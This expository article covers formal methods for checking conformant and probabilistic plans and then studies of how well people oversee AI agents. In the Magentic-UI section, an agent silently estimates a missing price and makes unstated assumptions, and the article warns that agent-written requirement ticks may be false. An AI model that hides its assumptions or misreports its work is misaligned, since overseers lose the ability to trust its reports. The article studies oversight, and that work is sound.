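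Grastien and Scala suggest in *CPCES* that the collected states can also justify the final plan. These states show a reviewer why simpler plans failed. But even if the 1,009-step plan succeeds in simulation from all 84 states, the reviewer has not confirmed that it works from the other 10¹⁶. For those, the reviewer must rely on the solver's final answer that no refuting state exists.

The reviewer could rely on simulation alone if the states formed a "basis", meaning that any plan that works from all of them works from every starting state. The two opposite corners of the open grid are a basis, and a person could check a plan from both by hand. But someone would first have to prove that they are a basis, and the states that CPCES collects do not always form one.

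### Counting failures exactly

For a probabilistic requirement, the reviewer needs to know the total probability of the starting states or runs in which the plan fails. Model counting programs count the assignments that satisfy a formula, and weighted versions add up the probabilities of those assignments.

*A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton, 2024) gives an example of a robot on a 3 × 3 grid. The robot starts in the left, middle or right column with probability 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. Its starting row is independent of its column and is top, middle or bottom with the same three probabilities. The robot can move sideways only in the top row, and it has to reach the centre with probability at least 0.75.

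The plan "up, left, right, down" fails if the robot starts in the right column or the bottom row. Adding 0.1 and 0.1 would count the bottom right square twice. A counting program can avoid this by rewriting the condition as "right column, or not right column and bottom row". The two alternatives can't both be true, so the program adds their probabilities. The column and the row are independent, so it multiplies theirs:

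0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The plan therefore succeeds with probability 0.81. Zhang and colleagues convert formulas into a form in which every "or" joins mutually exclusive alternatives and every "and" joins parts that share no variables. A program can then calculate the probability in time polynomial in the length of the converted formula. The conversion is the hard part because it can make the formula exponentially longer.

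Their planner also repeats a loop, but it can't require each new plan to work from every failing state found so far. If a wall cut off the bottom row, no plan would work from there, and a planner that had to cover a square in that row would wrongly report that the problem had no solution. Instead, the planner collects sets of failure conditions that together have a probability above 0.25, and each later plan has to remove at least one condition from every set. In the example, the proposed plans have success probabilities of 0.49, 0, 0, 0.72 and 0.81, in that order. The planner can propose useless plans along the way because it guarantees only that it never repeats a rejected one.

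### Estimating rare failures with a solver

When counting the failing runs exactly takes too long, a program can use a SAT solver to estimate their number. Suppose a plan involves 100 coin tosses and fails in 2⁶⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely runs, or about one in a trillion. Someone picking runs at random would need to sample about a trillion to see one failure.

A counting program starts with a formula whose solutions are the failing runs. It then adds random conditions that each remove about half of those runs, as in the proof of Toda's theorem. Some conditions require a random group of tosses to contain an even number of heads, and others require an odd number. If there are about 2⁶⁰ failing runs, 50 conditions leave about 2¹⁰ = 1,024, which is few enough for the solver to list. The program then multiplies the number left by 2⁵⁰ to estimate the original count.

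This estimate is within 10% of the true count at least 90% of the time. Repeating the procedure and taking the median makes larger errors much rarer. The program can find the right number of conditions by adding more until the solver can list every remaining run. Supratik Chakraborty, Kuldeep Meel and Moshe Vardi built a practical counter like this, ApproxMC, in 2013.

The rarity of failures matters less here than in sampling because the solver deduces failing runs from the formula, while sampling finds them only by chance. But the conditions on heads make the formula harder to solve, and the solver may run out of time. The method also requires a model written in logic, whereas sampling works with any simulator a program can run.

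A 10% error in the estimated failure rate is harmless if the plan is allowed to fail at most once in a billion runs and the estimate is one in a trillion. If the estimate is very close to the permitted rate, the reviewer needs a more precise count or has to reject the plan.

### A quick test that rejects some valid plans

Reviewers can avoid solvers by keeping track only of what they know for certain. In 1997, Chitta Baral and Tran Cao Son proposed an approximation in which every fact is true, false or unknown. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* gives the rule for updating these values. A fact is known to be true after an action in either of two cases:

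- The action makes it true under conditions that are already known to hold.
- It was known to be true before, and every effect that could make it false has a condition that is known not to hold.

A program applies the rule once per step and accepts the plan if every precondition is known to hold when its action is taken and the goal is known to hold at the end. The check takes polynomial time and never approves an invalid plan. Baral, Kreinovich and Trejo proved that, under certain conditions, finding a plan of polynomial length that passes the test is NP-complete instead of Σ2P-complete. Planning with complete knowledge is similar, in that checking a plan takes polynomial time and finding one of polynomial length is NP-complete.

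Some valid plans fail the test. If a parcel is on shelf A or shelf B, "reach into A, reach into B" always loads it. But the test can't establish that either reach succeeds, because the approximation treats the contents of both shelves as unknown and can't record that at least one of them holds a parcel. No other sequence of reaches would pass either, so a reviewer who relied on this test alone would have to leave the parcel unloaded.

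The result can also depend on how someone writes the model. Suppose an action empties a bin that may or may not be full. The test can establish that the bin is empty afterwards if the effect is written as "the bin becomes empty", but not if it is written as "if the bin is full, it becomes empty". Both versions describe the same action, so rewriting a model can sometimes keep the test from rejecting a valid plan without making the test weaker.

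Son, Tu and colleagues extended the approximation to models in which one change causes another in *Conformant Planning for Domains with Constraints*. In their example, a swinging ball knocks over the first of a row of dominoes, and each falling domino knocks over the next. No one knows which dominoes are standing at the start, but the last one is certain to be down after the swing. The test accepts this one-step plan however long the row is. Most of the planners they tried that didn't support such causal rules found no plan within 30 minutes when there were more than 500 dominoes.

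Son and colleagues' planners also split the starting knowledge into cases. If one case puts the parcel on shelf A and another puts it on shelf B, the test accepts the shelf plan in both. They report that their planners solved every benchmark they tried from the literature, and they consider losing some plans acceptable for the sake of efficiency. But the number of cases can grow quickly. Twenty independent "A or B" facts produce 2²⁰ cases, more than a million.

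### Splitting only the unknowns that interact

A reviewer can skip many of these combinations when the unknowns do not affect one another. In the example of the 20 shelves, the reviewer could check each shelf separately.

Hector Palacios and Hector Geffner built this idea into their translation of conformant planning into ordinary planning. The translation uses conditional facts such as "the robot has the parcel if the parcel started on shelf A". When the robot has the parcel in every possible case, an extra step combines the cases and records that the robot certainly has it.

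The number of cases depends on the model's width, roughly the largest number of unknown facts that together influence a single goal or precondition. The 20-shelf problem has width 1 and needs 40 cases. If there are 100 goals and each depends on three unknown facts, there are at most 100 × 2³ = 800 cases, but if each depends on 30, there are over 100 billion.

For any fixed limit on width, the translation has polynomial size and preserves every valid plan in models within that limit. In wider models, the same translation still excludes every invalid plan but may also exclude valid ones. Palacios and Geffner found that most benchmark problems have bounded width, and a planner based on their translation performed best in the conformant track of the 2006 International Planning Competition.

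Fang and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison of planners on the same 1,179 problems:

| Planner | Main technique | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| CPA(H) | Approximation with separate cases | 627 |
| T1 | Search guided by width | 702 |
| CPCES, two versions | Loop with a SAT solver | 473 and 481 |
| Fang and colleagues | SAT solver and repair of rejected plans | 989 |

CPA(H) still solved more than half the problems, so a reviewer can ask for plans that are easy to check without giving up most of what a planner can do. It also solved more than either version of CPCES, whose check accepts every valid plan. These totals don't show how many valid plans the approximation rejected, because planners also failed when their search was too slow or they could not read the problem file.

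The losses can be much larger on problems whose unknowns interact. On 18 grids with a swamp and a wall, T1 solved four and CPA(H) none, while one version of CPCES solved all 18. These models have a width of only two. Benchmark results may therefore overstate how well restricted planners would do on real tasks, if those tasks have more complicated interactions.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

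When a solver finds a refuting state, the reviewer can simulate the plan from that state without trusting the solver. When it finds none, the approval depends on both the solver and the formula being correct. A small mistake in the formula can lead to a bad plan being approved. For example, a plan fails if a precondition is false or the goal is not reached. If a programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", the formula would have no solution for any plan whose actions have no preconditions, so the check would approve all such plans.

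Errors can also enter before the program writes the formula. Fang and colleagues found that the software their planner used to read problem files misinterpreted one group of problems, treating some facts that could be true together as mutually exclusive. A check based on that reading would leave out the states in which those facts are true together, and even a perfect solver would not detect the omission.

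When a formula has no solution, many SAT solvers can write out a proof of this that a much smaller program can check. The reviewer then has to trust only the small program and the formula. These proofs can be enormous, as expected if coNP problems have no short proofs in general. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle a question about colouring whole numbers, and the proof was about 200 terabytes.

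If the check is sound, people don't need to trust the planner that proposes the plans, because a poor planner only produces more rejections. They do need to trust it when it reports that no plan exists, because a mistaken report would make them give up on a task they could have done.

For probabilistic plans, the reviewer also relies on the probabilities in the model and on the counting program. If the solver misses some failing runs, the plan will look safer than it is. The three-valued test uses much less code, all of which a programmer could read in one sitting. Most of the remaining risk is then in the model. If the starting knowledge wrongly rules out a parcel on shelf C, neither the solver nor the three-valued test will check that possibility, and any proof the solver writes will omit it too.

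## What people catch when they review the plans of AI agents

Before a solver can check the shelf plan, someone has to specify that a parcel might be on shelf C, what the robot's actions do, and what counts as a completed delivery. People still have to do this work when machines do the formal checking, and studies of people reviewing AI agents give some idea of how well they do it.

### Decisions that no solver makes

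A solver can't correct errors in the model it receives, such as a starting state that the warehouse staff left out. It also can't detect that the goal "a parcel is loaded" allows the robot to load another customer's parcel.

People also have to choose the threshold θ. Whether losing one parcel in ten is acceptable depends on what the parcels contain and what a second attempt costs. The tolerance ε needs a similar decision, because a reviewer who estimates success rates to within 0.05 may approve a plan for θ = 0.9 that succeeds only 86% of the time. If the robot loses a parcel, someone has to answer to the customer, even if the plan came with a correct proof.

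These reasons for human review do not depend on the difference in difficulty between checking a plan and finding one. If P = PP, a program could quickly find the best plan of limited length for any model of this kind, including one with the wrong goal. If checking were as hard as finding, people would still have to choose the goal. V measures the effort of checking a plan and G the effort of finding one, and neither includes the work of deciding what the model should contain.

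AI can help with some of this, for example by listing starting states that the staff have overlooked. It seems to be worse at choosing what to aim for. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI systems with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Approving a plan before the agent acts

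He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran a controlled experiment on this kind of review. They recruited 347 people online to work on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model. They analysed results from 248 of them, after excluding the rest for reasons such as failing attention checks. For each task, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan first and, independently, about half could correct the agent's actions during the simulation, which made four groups of 60 to 64 people.

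Three of the six plans were flawed. In the currency task, for instance, the user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left one exchange out.

All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The table gives the answers of the 127 people who could not edit plans. The last column shows the group that also could not correct the agent's actions.

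| Task | Plan | Share who trusted it | Correct results without human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones. Their approval was therefore no evidence that a plan was correct. Half of the plans they reviewed were flawed, and so were half of those they approved.

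Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since the agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite the flaw in its plan. Review failed most clearly on the currency plan, which most people trusted even though it never worked as written. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and nobody could have prevented that by reading the plan.

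Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. On a five-point scale, quality fell from 3.8 to 3.6 in one editing group and 3.7 in the other, mainly because people damaged plans that had been correct. The alarm plan, for example, fell from 5.0 to 4.3 and 4.8. Editing improved the currency plan from 2.0 to 2.3 and 2.4, but only 10% and 13% of the results were correct. He and colleagues had excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans each, so the true decline may have been a little larger.

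The group that could step in at both stages got 56% of the results right, compared with 54% for the group that could not step in at all. The difference was not statistically significant. Editing increased mental effort and frustration.

The experiment probably understates what a motivated expert would catch. The participants were reviewing plans for tasks that were not their own, earned only £0.05 for each good plan or correct result, and had just learned the rule about one action per step from a short tutorial. Newer agents would probably avoid such an elementary mistake, but the remaining flaws in their plans may be harder to see.

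### Reviewing what an agent has done

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser. People can interrupt the agent, edit its plan and read its trace, which records its steps and its stated reasons for them. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

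In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although residents pay a different price. Like leaving shelf C out of the starting knowledge, an assumption like this can make the answer wrong even if every later step is correct.

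Ticket prices also varied from day to day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Others changed their goals after seeing partial results, or decided that five of the six recipes they had asked for were enough. A formal check would need a fixed goal, but these users were still working out theirs while the agent was running.

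The second study tested three ways of summarising a trace: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different tasks, which may explain some of this difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often gave as their reason that the agent's process looked reasonable, and this happened most with the flowchart.

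In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the original display with a new one that linked the specification to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged two right and two wrong answers with each display.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
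| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the reported percentages and averages. The new display did not help people catch more wrong answers. Its small advantage in accuracy came from two right answers that people rejected with the original display. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new display. This was the clearest change, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few participants.

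The extra confidence may come from how the researchers made the display. They wrote the list of requirements by hand, following the agent's account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Reviewers can't test a green tick directly, the way they can test a critic's refuting state.

Participants also tended to check what was easy. Nine of the twelve went over things like arithmetic, and people often missed errors elsewhere in the same task. A program can check arithmetic, so reviewers would do better to spend their few minutes on the agent's assumptions and sources.

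### Judging research proposals

Research plans rarely come with a formal model, so reviewers have to judge whether an idea is promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models make that judgment about AI safety research, which matters for proposals to have AI carry out and review such research.

Baig and colleagues had a language model write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements the researchers were strongly confident in, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

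Most of the other models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

The human figure is also an estimate. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues took the score of a randomly chosen researcher who had not taken part in the discussion behind the original judgement, then checked which proposal scored higher. The two scores could come from different people. For the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

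Before discussion and filtering for strong confidence, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. The two steps together raised agreement to 68%. The study measured agreement between people from different discussion pairs, so the increase doesn't just come from partners persuading each other. Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal. Two reviewers can catch such mistakes with little effort by comparing notes before they approve a plan.

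Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so agreement between experts doesn't show that they are right. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

An AI reviewer's results can depend heavily on its instructions. With standard instructions, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, accepted all the sound research proposals in *SoundnessBench* (2026) but identified only 5.4% of those that experts considered unsound. With more aggressive instructions, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. Someone has to decide whether accepting an unsound proposal is worse than rejecting a sound one, much as someone has to choose θ for a probabilistic plan.

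Once the research is finished, reviewers can examine the results instead of guessing how promising the idea is, if they have the records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) covers 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. A reviewer needs the random seeds or execution traces to reproduce a run. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but seeds or traces for only 38%.

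### Whether people find checking easier than planning

None of these studies shows whether checking a plan takes people less work than making one. Participants in the study by He and colleagues edited the agent's plans but never wrote their own. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people how many minutes they would need to do each task themselves, but did not time them. In their third study, many participants checked an answer by repeating the task in the browser, so their checking time included much of the work of finding the answer. In *TASTE*, researchers judged proposals that an AI had written.

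To measure how much harder it is for people to find a plan than to check one, an experiment would need to have the same participants plan some tasks from scratch and check supplied plans for others of similar difficulty, with the tasks randomly assigned to planning or checking. Some of the supplied plans would need to contain known flaws, and the experiment would need to compare accuracy as well as time. Participants in the third Magentic-UI study took about four minutes per answer and missed 11 of the 24 wrong ones. Their checks may have been quick only because they were incomplete, and their times give little idea of how long a reliable check would take.

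What reviewers catch probably varies with the task and the person. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) argues that in university mathematics some checks are limited and take little effort, while others take nearly as much competence as doing the work. A student who has never learned to construct a proof may be unable to find the error in one. Osano therefore recommends that students learn to do a task before they hand it to AI, and that they delegate only as much as they can verify independently. He does not test these recommendations, and he leaves open whether the ability to check must depend on earlier practice or does so because of how mathematics has been taught.

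Some experimental evidence supports the concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI weakened the developers' understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code. If the same happens with planning, people who leave all of it to AI will gradually find plans harder to check, and V will rise for them even if the plans stay the same.

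### Testing whether the approvers understand

Bodkin and colleagues focus on AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised it and approved the result. The person can do this without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues also examined major open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grew.

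One proposal is for companies to submit to comprehension audits, which resemble the oral examination for a doctorate. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. No single person has to know everything, but every key aspect needs someone on the team who understands it.

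The team must thoroughly understand the design of the work, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, but needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

If the team fails, it can appeal, but it has to stop developing that work and hold back any release that depends on it until it can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the company suspends the unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published scheme for frontier AI that makes human understanding a condition for continuing development in this way.

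In the delivery robot example, an auditor could ask the operators why the model excludes a parcel on shelf C. If no one knows, the auditor has found a weakness that a solver would miss. People might also review more carefully if they know they could be asked. Bodkin and colleagues expect this because a 1996 experiment found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

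But people can explain a plan without being able to find its flaws. The Magentic-UI users who accepted wrong answers could often say why the agent's process seemed reasonable, and they might have explained it fluently to an auditor. Auditors could test whether a team finds flaws by planting known errors in some of the work.

The audits also cover only a sample of the work. If a team doesn't understand one in five of its contributions, ten random audits will find at least one of these about 89% of the time. If it misunderstands only one in a thousand, ten audits will miss it 99% of the time. Audits can therefore show that a team has stopped understanding what it approves, but they are unlikely to catch one bad plan that everyone has misunderstood.
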